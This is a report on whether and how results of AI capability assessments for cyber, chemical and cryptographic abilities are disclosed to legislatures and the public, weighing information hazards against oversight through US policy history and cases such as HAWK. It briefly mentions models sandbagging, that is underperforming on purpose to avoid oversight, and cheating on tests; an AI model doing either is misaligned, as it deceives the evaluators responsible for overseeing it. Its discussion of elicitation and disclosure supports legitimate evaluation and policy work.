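# Disclosing AI Capability Assessments to Legislatures and the Public, and the "Roadmap to Adversaries" Objection

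## AI capability assessments and who learns their results

An AI capability assessment, or evaluation, is a structured test of what an AI model can do. This report covers assessments of abilities that bear on security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Most of them test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A critical finding is a test result showing that a model has, or is close to having, an ability that could cause severe harm.

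People outside the testing process usually cannot work out such a finding for themselves. Much of the testing happens before a model is released, often on a version the public never gets. Developers frequently give US government testers a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department agency that houses the government's AI testing center.) Legislators and citizens therefore depend on what testers choose, or are legally required, to tell them.

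### How an assessment runs

In January 2026, NIST asked for comments on draft guidance for automated tests, in which software gives a model fixed tasks and scores its output. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes the draft's three parts: setting the objective and choosing the tasks, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results.

Choosing the tasks is hard because testers can rarely try the real thing. They can't let a model attack a working power station to see whether it could shut it down, so they build stand-ins. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, used two "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for practice attacks. One holds a 32-step attack on a company's network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.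 A model has to combine several skills to complete either attack. In chemistry, the private company Scale published a test called DualChem in October 2026 through a partnership with the US testing center, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). An "uplift" study instead compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. NIST is taking comments on draft guidance for such studies until February 22, 2027.

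A bare model answering a single prompt shows little of what it can do. Testers bring out the rest through elicitation, which means improving the prompts, giving the model tools and a "scaffold" (software that lets it act step by step and see the results), and sometimes training it further. OpenAI's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, aims to match what a determined attacker could get out of the model. The company tests at the highest system settings, with its best scaffolds, on a version that almost never refuses a request for safety reasons. If it plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), the tests should also account for retraining, since anyone could then retrain the model.

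*Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found that changing the elicitation affected results on certain tasks much more than changing the model version. The paper treats a claim about a model's ability that leaves out the elicitation as a claim only about a test setup.

Testers then score the model. The score may be the share of tasks it completed or the number of steps it got through on a range. UK AISI also calculates a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which a model still succeeds 80 percent of the time. Testers compare the score with a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which extra duties or safeguards apply. Thresholds are often descriptions rather than numbers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for instance, covered models capable of "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts"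 who want to make or acquire weapons of mass destruction. Deciding whether a model that solved 60 percent of the tasks meets such a description takes judgment, and two competent teams could disagree.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that completes the simulated attack has shown that it can do so, but a model that fails may just have needed a larger budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One of UK AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that UK AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 2.5 million, the limit UK AISI uses for its shorter cyber tasks, would have recorded a failure every time.

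Performance on the institute's two attack scenarios rose log-linearly with computing power, so each tenfold increase produced about the same amount of further progress. The researchers saw no plateau, which leaves evaluators no obvious point at which to stop adding computing power. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by UK AISI and the security company Irregular, similarly concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. The Decoder reported in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents...* that more computing time raised success rates by up to 25 percent in the institute's tests, with marked gains in cybersecurity and software development.

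Tests can also be too easy to show a model's limits. The longest task in UK AISI's suite of narrow cyber problems would take an expert 12 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks even on the small budget, so UK AISI could not tell from that suite where either model would start to fail. A model might also sandbag, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines as deliberately underperforming in a test, often to avoid further oversight. For reasons like these, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

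The lower bound applies only to what was tested. A simulated network may be easier to break into than a defended one, and a model that cheats on its test can score above its real ability. But a finding that a model is below the threshold goes out of date in a way that a critical finding does not, because better tools or a bigger budget can bring the same model above the threshold months later. A reporting duty that covers only pre-release tests would miss this change.

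### Who tests, with what access and at whose expense

Developers test their own models first. They have complete access and pay for the work themselves, but they also have the most to gain from a reassuring result. Outside evaluators get access to an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Among these evaluators, METR is funded by donations, while Irregular and Scale are businesses whose customers include AI developers.

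The US government's main civilian tester of AI models began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It leads the government's unclassified evaluations, which focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and relies on voluntary agreements with companies for access to their models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Specialists from more than ten agencies contribute through a taskforce called TRAINS, which NIST describes in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) that the center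 has no permanent leader and receives $10 million of public money a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codebreaking, hacking and foreign eavesdropping for the United States, also tests models, using the intelligence budget. In May 2026, people familiar with the matter told Defense One that the agency had been testing Anthropic's Mythos, which Anthropic had held back from full release because of its cyber abilities (*'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access to AI models*). The administration was then split over whether the Commerce Department or the US spy agencies should come first in evaluating models. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted the NSA to have early access and Commerce to keep a role. The choice of tester affects who learns the results, because Commerce's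 center tended to publish some of its work, while the NSA works in secret by default.

UK AISI is a publicly funded government body that depends on developers' cooperation. It has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023 and publishes some of its findings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists a shared understanding "among governments, industry, and the public" as one of its purposes.

### Four audiences

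The possible responses to a finding depend on who learns of it. A developer can delay the release or add safeguards, and executive agencies can start hardening networks. Legislators can hold hearings and change the law, and members of the public can decide which AI systems to use and whom to vote for.

A duty to inform one of these four audiences does not extend to the others. Unless a law requires disclosure, a company that discovers a danger in its own tests may keep the finding private. If it does report to the Commerce Department, no committee of Congress has to be told. Officials can brief a few legislators privately, and those legislators may then have no right to repeat what they heard to colleagues or voters. Publication informs all four audiences at once, which makes it attractive but also leads to the security objection.

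When a government agency tests a model, the developer may have to wait for the results. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", a phrase that the think tank IAPS highlighted in its response to the order.

### US arrangements before June 2026

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (October 30, 2023) created the first federal duty to report AI test results. Its section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense. The section directed the Commerce Secretary to require ongoing reports to the federal government from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general models with potentially dangerous abilities. The reports had to cover training plans, the protection of the model's weights,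 and the results of red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker. Until NIST wrote detailed guidance, the results had to include tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to get, found and exploited software flaws, or could copy itself.

Biden used computing power as an interim trigger. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences.

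These results went to executive agencies. Section 4.2 did not require anyone to publish them or pass them to Congress. That was probably deliberate, because in the next section Biden told the Treasury to issue a public report on how financial institutions should manage AI-related cyber risks. Trump rescinded the whole order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

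A second channel was a set of voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which the AI Safety Institute announced in August 2024 (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*). The institute got access to each company's major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service, and they did not cover the other frontier developers.

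Biden's October 2024 directive to the security agencies, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), went furthest in specifying who should receive which results. It kept testing voluntary for companies and divided the work among government agencies. The AI Safety Institute would lead unclassified tests, the NSA would develop the capacity for rapid classified testing of how far a model could speed up cyberattacks, and the Energy Department would cover nuclear and radiological risks. Every agency that tested a model had to share the results with the institute within 30 days of finishing the test, subject to the rules on classified information.

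The institute was to give the developer feedback on the results before release. It would also be the main channel for telling the company if any agency decided that its model could do significant harm to public safety. The institute also had to report to the president at least once a year, through the national security adviser. Each report would summarize the findings, state whether the models needed fixes and whether the fixes had worked, and judge how good the test methods were. The memorandum's section on testing ordered guidance for developers on how to measure dangerous abilities, but it did not provide for publishing the findings or reporting them to Congress. The first annual report was due in July 2025, six months after Biden left office.

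Voluntary testing continued after the administration that issued both documents left office. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its two earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings and let evaluators from across the government take part. NIST's announcement mentions sharing information and helping companies improve their products, but does not mention publication.

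On the terms made public, none of the four arrangements provided for publishing findings. The center chose to publish evaluations, including one of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Trump administration officials paused the center's public reports in June 2026 simply by instructing it to do so. Assessments of Chinese models have continued to appear.

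The 2024 memorandum contained a partial rule for the most serious cases. The developer would be told of the danger, but with no deadline, and the president would get a yearly summary, which might arrive long after the model had gone on sale. The rule did not provide for telling legislators or the public. The dispute is over whether they should be told and, more broadly, whom testers must tell about a critical finding, how soon, and in how much detail.

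## What a finding reveals at each level of detail

A developer can disclose a finding in more or less detail. It might announce in one sentence that its model has become dangerously good at hacking, or it might post the attack code the model wrote. A good reason to keep the code private may not justify withholding the announcement, so anyone weighing the security objection has to know what the developer would release.

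### Six levels of detail

In this invented example, a company tests a new model on ten simulated attacks against a corporate network. The model completes six, while its predecessor completed one. During the tests, it also finds two unpatched flaws in common software, one in a file-transfer program and one in a remote-login tool. The company can choose how much of this to release.

| Level of detail | Contents of the release in the invented example |
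|---|---|
| The fact of testing | The company tested the model's cyber abilities. |
| The threshold result | The model crossed the company's threshold for severe cyber ability. |
| The score | The model completed 6 of 10 attacks, against 1 of 10 for its predecessor. |
| The test tasks and the threshold itself | The ten simulated attacks, and the rule that five completed attacks count as "severe" |
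| The elicitation methods | The prompts, software tools and token budget that got the model to six |
| The specific flaws or procedures | The two flaws, and the code the model wrote to exploit them |

Each row adds detail to the ones above it, but a company can release the information in any combination of rows. It might report the two flaws to the software's makers without telling anyone the score.

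### Information hazards

Releasing a finding can create an information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined this as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the kind of information involved. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the specifics. One of his examples is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes just showing that something is possible helps imitators, because they then know that an attempt can succeed. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public. Adversaries have countless possible ways to do harm, and a government that keeps talking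 about one of them shortens their search. Bostrom calls the risk an enemy hazard when the information strengthens an actual or potential enemy.

In the invented example, the two flaws are a data hazard. The news that a model can complete most of the attacks is an idea hazard if it surprises the adversary. Otherwise, it is at most an attention hazard.

Bostrom set out only to catalogue harms. He did not assess how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of the same information. A critic who shows that a release creates an information hazard still has to weigh the possible harm against what defenders and legislators would gain.

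### What defenders, legislators and adversaries learn

Knowing only that a model was tested gives a defender almost nothing to act on. It is more useful to legislators, who can't ask for a result if they don't know there was a test. Jim VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. An adversary who knows a model was tested learns that the company has a model worth testing, which the adversary could usually have guessed.

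In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). People who run networks can take such news as a reason to patch faster. Legislators learn that the developer considers the ability dangerous, and can check whether the promised limits followed. But they can't tell how strict the threshold was or how far the model exceeded it. An adversary learns that current methods can produce the ability, and which company's model is worth stealing.

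In the invented example, the score shows that successful attacks rose from one in ten to six in ten, which is the best sign of how fast the danger is growing. Outsiders can also use the score to question the result, because ten attacks are a small sample. If the two models were equally able, the new one would still do at least this much better by luck about 3 times in 100. Six successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. A legislator's technical adviser could not raise either point from the threshold result alone.

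The score tells the adversary little more than the threshold result did, because knowing that the model scored six doesn't help anyone break into a network. A detailed breakdown is riskier. If the company reported that the model beat every network running one brand of firewall and failed against all the others, attackers would know which networks to try.

Technical reports usually include both the test tasks and the threshold, but a developer can publish one without the other. Publishing the rule that five attacks count as "severe" poses almost no security risk and lets legislators judge whether the threshold is sensible. Publishing the ten simulated networks helps other evaluators rerun the test on rival models, but it also gives an adversary a place to train its own attack software. It can also spoil the test, because a later model may have seen the tasks in training. In biology and chemistry,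 even the questions can be sensitive, since a good set may show which steps experts consider hardest in making a weapon.

Elicitation methods matter to reviewers because, as METR found, the setup can change a result more than the choice of model version does. A reviewer who knows that the testers stopped after a small token budget will discount a reassuring score. But an adversary with access to any capable model can copy the same methods. Here too the company can publish only part of the information. Reviewers would get most of what they need from the size of the budget and a general description of the tools. The company can withhold the exact prompts and code, since these mainly help someone repeat the attacks.

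The two flaws in the example are the most urgent to keep secret, because an attacker could use them the same day. A legislator has almost no use for them and doesn't need to know which line of a file-transfer program is faulty. The flaws become less dangerous as users install the fixes, but an elicitation method that worked on one target may work on the next one, with a stronger model. So the table's order of detail doesn't quite match the order of danger, and a rule that withheld only the specific flaws could allow the elicitation method to be published, even though it is the more lasting hazard.

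### Telling the maker first

Security researchers usually handle software flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds the flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to write a fix, and tells the public once the fix is available. The NSA's advisories include joint guidance on establishing this practice.

In the invented example, the company would write to the makers of the file-transfer program and the remote-login tool and agree on a publication date, say 90 days away. The company would not have to withhold the score until then, because nobody can work out the flaws from "6 of 10".

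The practice depends on someone being responsible for the faulty product and able to repair it, and on users being able to install the repair before attackers find the flaw. Common programs usually meet these conditions, but a mathematical weakness in an encryption method may not, because thousands of products can use the method and each would need to replace it.

A dangerous ability meets the conditions for coordinated disclosure even less well. The developer can delay the model or add safeguards, but it can't undo the fact that models of this kind can now complete six attacks out of ten, and a rival may soon build another. The many organizations that run networks most need time to prepare, and a private letter to one developer doesn't reach them. Coordinated disclosure therefore works well for deciding when to publish the two flaws, but only partly for deciding when to publish the threshold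 result.

### HAWK: publishing almost everything

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, one of the fullest releases of an AI security finding. It describes an attack that the model Claude Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. It had passed two rounds of expert review over two years, but nobody had deployed it.

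Anthropic published the flaw, an unexpected symmetry in the mathematical structure on which HAWK relies. It also reported that, for the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, but users would have to double the key size to get the security they had expected. Anthropic also released demonstration code and, with academic partners, built CryptanalysisBench, a set of tasks that lets others measure the same ability in other models.

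The release also described the elicitation. One researcher, who did not specialize in HAWK's branch of cryptography, supervised several copies of the model as they worked together with mathematical software and access to published research. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For a second attack, on a weakened version of the common cipher AES, the company published its researcher's prompts verbatim. Claude at first said the task was impossible. The researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a good deal of prompting, and later reminded it that the aim was hard, original findings. Claude then found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far from practical.

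Anthropic followed coordinated disclosure for the HAWK flaw. It told the designers in June, shared advance copies with the US government and industry, and timed its release to coincide with a notice on NIST's public mailing list. Since no product used HAWK, criminals had nothing to break into using the flaw. Publication also let outsiders check the result by running the attack and seeing whether it recovered keys. Checking is harder without a working attack. For example, two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result.

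However, an adversary with a comparable model could apply the release's advice about teamwork, persistence and cost to cryptography that people do use. It is hard to say how much this helped anyone, since multi-agent setups and encouraging prompts were already known. But a reviewer who asked only whether HAWK was in use would have missed that the methods could work on other targets. Anthropic ended by asking how researchers should react if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world consequences.

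### The Five Eyes warning: publishing almost nothing

A month earlier, on June 22, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had gone to the other extreme. Their *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published by the NSA, warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defense in cyberspace. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said.

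The agencies described the danger in general terms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* quotes them as saying that AI lowers the barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, refers to frontier AI's ability to find and exploit flaws "at unprecedented speed and scale". None of this wording reveals a test result, and it is less specific than the threshold result in the invented example because it doesn't tie the danger to a particular assessment.

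An adversary could learn very little from the agencies' statement. Anthropic had already said, when it launched Mythos Preview, that the model could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software the company tried. The agencies added a forecast, which CyberScoop read as a warning that hacking abilities like those of the leading restricted models would be broadly available to the public within the year. An adversary might have planned around that date, but banks and hospitals could use it to plan too.

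Because of this caution, nobody outside the agencies can check the warning. A business leader has no score to examine to see why the agencies wrote "months," and a legislator cannot tell whether they saw something new in a classified test or extended a trend everyone could see. The warning supports general preparation, such as faster patching, but gives little help to someone deciding what to fix first.

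### The cryptography statement: withholding the target

The question Anthropic raised in July became practical within months. On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand a future quantum computer. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. NIST published a short notice on December 3 that named no algorithms.

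On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the findings in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

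Readers could still learn a good deal. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and "have always existed", so the cause is not a programming mistake in one product. NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, so defenders know where to move and adversaries know not to look for the weaknesses there. Two companies had succeeded separately, so the discovery was probably not a fluke. Neither company saw an immediate threat to the public, but both took the problem seriously enough that they were moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

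Outsiders had begun guessing the target before that statement appeared. On December 2, the NSA had advised operators to inventory the algorithms they used and to look particularly for those outside its approved lists, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Elliptic curves are the mathematical basis of much of the encryption on the web. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Filippo Valsorda (2026), who maintains a well-known cryptography library, noticed the same day that this wording singled out P-256, a smaller and very widely used curve, and that the agency had not listed RSA, an older method. He concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack needed no quantum computer, since the news had come from AI companies and nobody had mentioned progress in quantum hardware.

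In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, the security engineer Ryan Hurst (2026) was less sure that the list pointed to a new attack. The agency had recommended P-384 and long RSA keys before, so he thought it would have named them again even if nobody had found a flaw. This is a good point, because a clue is informative only if the agency would have written something different had the flaw been elsewhere. Valsorda had also noticed that the NSA now accepted a type of mixed old-and-new encryption it had previously advised against. That was a real change, but it was evidence of haste and only weak evidence about the target.

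People with inside information then supplied some of the missing detail. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that the government or the companies had briefed his firm. When asked what to replace, he told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected, in posts collected by the blogger Michael Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, drew the same inference from the advisory as Valsorda, then added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. He cautioned that cryptographers call a method broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet use the weakness against a working system.

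VandeHei wrote that, according to his sources, at least three companies, including Google "to a lesser extent", had reported unexpectedly fast progress. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If that is right, an adversary has learned that the remaining obstacle may be partly a lack of money and chips, which is more useful than anything in the joint statement.

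The official releases kept the methods private, but people were publicly speculating about the target within a day. Some of this was hard to avoid, because operators can't replace a weak algorithm unless someone tells them which algorithms to look for, and any advice precise enough to follow also gives attackers a hint. An agency can weaken the hint by repeating its standing guidance, as Hurst thought the NSA might have done, but this also makes the advice less useful to defenders.

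The missing detail also hurt defenders. Valsorda suggested RSA as a temporary refuge for some systems, while Prince advised treating RSA as affected, so an operator who read both would not have known whether the stopgap was safe. Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that vague official statements were driving people toward a rushed upgrade that would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline. He adds that people were confusing the secret findings with a separate Anthropic paper on lattices, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, which outside cryptographers did not consider a threat. The companies cleared up that confusion on December 5 with a single sentence that revealed nothing about their methods, and they could probably have done so earlier.

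### Whether a bare announcement can direct research

Even an announcement with no technical content can change what an adversary does. Suppose, in another invented case, that an AI search for a weakness in one encryption method would cost a foreign agency $20 million, and success would be worth $200 million to it. The search is worth the money if the chance of success is above 10 percent. The agency's analysts put the chance at 3 percent, so it does nothing. Then two American companies announce that they have found such weaknesses. The analysts raise their estimate to 40 percent, and the agency pays for the search. This is an example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because the agency acted on learning that the search can succeed, without learning any of the mathematics.

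If the analysts had already put the chance at 30 percent, the announcement would have changed nothing, because the agency would have been searching anyway. The hazard therefore depends on what the adversary believed beforehand. By December 2026 any attentive agency knew from the HAWK release that a model could find flaws that experts had missed, and P-256 was an obvious thing to study because so much of the internet uses it. Such an agency would have learned from the December announcements that the approach had also worked on cryptography in current use, for two companies working separately. This made the announcements more informative, but it also suggests that a capable adversary might have made the discovery without being told, which makes secrecy less protective. Outsiders can't see how a foreign agency revised its estimates, so any confident figure for the effect is a guess.

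Secrecy can also be a signal. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post based on two unnamed sources. Anthropic's work had reportedly been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering a rule that would let it see significant findings first. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies complied, and reports that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

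The pause may have limited how much there was to steal. But once the press reported it, a foreign agency could infer that the NSA considered this line of research valuable enough to stop. Bostrom had warned that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is worth pursuing. The companies' confirmation on December 5 probably added little to what such an agency could already infer from the NSA's advisory and the press.

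How useful the hint is to an adversary depends on time. Schneier expected a halt to OpenAI's cryptography research to help for only a few months, until openly available models caught up. An early warning helps defenders who start replacing weak algorithms in that period, even if it also alerts attackers. It helps less with encrypted messages that adversaries have already recorded and stored, as the NSA says they are doing. If the warning leads an attacker to the right algorithm, faster migration can't protect those copies.

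## How US government evaluations became classified

Anthropic and OpenAI could decide what to reveal about the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026, because their own researchers had found them with their own models. If an NSA team had found the same weaknesses while testing one of those models, an official could have classified the result, and an employee who disclosed it could have faced prosecution.

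The government's power to keep a finding secret depends heavily on who did the testing. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a new system of cyber tests and made the process classified. A week later, reports emerged that officials had told the Commerce Department's testing center to stop publishing its own, unclassified work. In August, the White House finished a framework for reviewing new models, which an official described as unclassified but declined to release. Only the cyber tests relied on classification for their secrecy. An agency can withhold an unclassified result by not publishing it, without having to show that publication would do any harm.

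### What the government may classify

Presidents set the rules for classified information by executive order. Obama issued the current rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). They still applied in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, a post by ISOO, the National Archives office that oversees the classification system.

An official can classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have "original classification authority", a power held by the president, the vice president, agency heads and a limited number of named subordinates. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must concern one of eight listed subjects. And the official must judge that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to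 identify or describe the damage.

Suppose the NSA runs the ten simulated attacks from the earlier invented example on a company's unreleased model, and the model completes six. The company owns the model, but the NSA produced the score, so the score is the government's information. The subject condition is also easy to satisfy, because almost any government test of a model's hacking or weapons-related abilities would fit at least one category. One category covers "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations, infrastructures" and the like when they relate to national security, and another covers scientific and technological matters related to national security. Weapons of mass destruction have their own category, which would include most biology and chemistry tests, and another category covers both intelligence methods and cryptology.

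Classification therefore depends mostly on the damage condition. An official could describe in a sentence the damage from disclosing the two unpatched flaws in the example. Describing the damage from disclosing only the score is harder, because the official would have to argue that "6 of 10" by itself helps an adversary. Courts and colleagues tend to defer to officials on such predictions, and the order doesn't require officials to show that the damage is likely.

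The order also does not ask the official to weigh the damage against what hospitals, banks or legislators would gain from knowing. Officials consider the public interest only later, when deciding whether to declassify the information, and even then only in "exceptional cases". This is a large omission for AI findings, because many of the people who need to act on a warning about hacking run private networks and have no security clearance.

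### Rules meant to limit secrecy

Obama's order contains rules that favor disclosure. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify something, officials shouldn't classify it. They must mark which portions of a document are classified and which are not. If only a small part is classified, they should put it in a separate addendum where practicable, so that the rest can circulate more widely. For the invented test, these rules support publishing a report with the score and putting the flaws and the attack code in a secret addendum.

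Under another rule, however, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if the collection reveals something that the individual items don't. For example, ten unclassified scores for ten models might together show which kinds of network American models can't yet break into. An agency could use this rule to keep a whole series of evaluations secret, but it would have to identify what additional information the collection revealed.

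Classification also has a time limit. The official sets a date or event for declassification based on how long the information will stay sensitive. If the official can't settle on an earlier date, the default is ten years, and the official can extend it to 25. A finding about an AI model classified in 2026 under the default would become public in 2036, probably long after openly available models had surpassed the one tested. Officials who based the date on how long the finding would stay sensitive would often choose one only months away.

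The order forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. It also bars classification of basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security. A report on an AI test can embarrass the tester as well as the developer. For example, a government team might run a model with too small a token budget, report that it was harmless, and later learn that criminals were using it to break into banks. Officials could not lawfully classify the report to hide the mistake.

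But the ban is hard to enforce because it concerns motive. The same report might also describe sensitive test tasks, and an outsider who can't read it can't tell why it was classified. People with authorized access can challenge a classification without retribution and appeal to a panel of senior officials. Members of the public can't use that procedure, but as ISOO explains, they can request a declassification review and appeal the result to the same panel. To do so, they need to know that the report exists.

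### Nuclear weapons data

A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, covers nuclear weapons. The 1946 act created a category called Restricted Data, and the 1954 act that replaced it kept the category. Restricted Data includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, except what the government has since removed. A document containing such data is secret from the moment someone writes it, without an official having to decide so, so people call the information "born secret".

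The definition also applies regardless of who owns the information. If a company tested its own model on its own computers and the model produced a workable detail of a bomb design, the transcript might be Restricted Data even if no government employee had seen it. Courts have never settled whether the government can enforce this against people who work out the information independently. But a company that wants to test its model's nuclear abilities has good reason to work with the Energy Department, which can legally hold both the questions and the answers.

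The law is less relevant to general findings. A company could probably publish that a model answered 40 of 50 weapons questions correctly, because that result doesn't describe how to build anything. It might not be able to publish the questions themselves if experts with access to secret designs wrote them.

### Why a company's own results are usually not classified

Outside the nuclear field, a company's own finding usually fails the ownership condition, because the government did not produce, pay for or originate the information. Obama's order is also directed at the executive branch, and it doesn't forbid a private citizen with no clearance or government contract from publishing her own research. These limits probably help explain why the NSA reportedly asked AI companies to pause their cryptography work in the fall of 2026 rather than ordering them to keep quiet.

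A company's test result does not become classified when the company sends it to an agency. The agency may classify its own analysis of the company's data, but the company still has the original, which it produced without the government's help. By the same reasoning, the Biden-era requirement to report red-team results to the Commerce Department did not classify the companies' own copies.

If a company such as Irregular or Scale ran a test under a contract with the NSA, the results would be information produced "for" the government, and an official could classify them. Contractors and grantees who come across information they believe needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

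What a developer can publish changes again when the government shares classified information with it. Anyone who restates classified information in a new document has to classify that document accordingly. Suppose the NSA tells a developer, in confidence, that the government's threshold is five completed attacks out of ten. The developer can still announce that its model completed six attacks in its own tests, but it can't add that six is above the government's threshold. OpenAI could announce in September that Astra had reached a "critical" threshold because the threshold was OpenAI's own. If the NSA had set it, the public might have learned Astra's score but not that the score had reached the threshold.

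### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2, 2026. Its third section, about a page long, deals with government testing of AI models.

Section 3 gave three cabinet secretaries 60 days to set up the new arrangements: the Treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency). They had to consult the White House and the Commerce Department, the latter through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The text does not mention CAISI itself, which had tested more models than any other civilian agency and had signed three new agreements a month earlier.

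Paragraph (a) required the agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the process was classified before anyone had designed it, officials who later ran a test would treat results as secret by default and need a reason to release them. Biden's 2024 memorandum had kept unclassified testing alongside the NSA's classified work.

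The process covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Biological and chemical testing stayed with CAISI and other agencies under their existing arrangements.

The NSA's director makes the determination, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other defense officials. Taken literally, the wording has the director set the threshold, but it leaves some doubt about whether the director also decides if a particular model is above it. Paragraph (b) says only that developers can engage "the Federal Government" on that question. It would be odd for anyone but the NSA to apply a secret threshold that its director had set.

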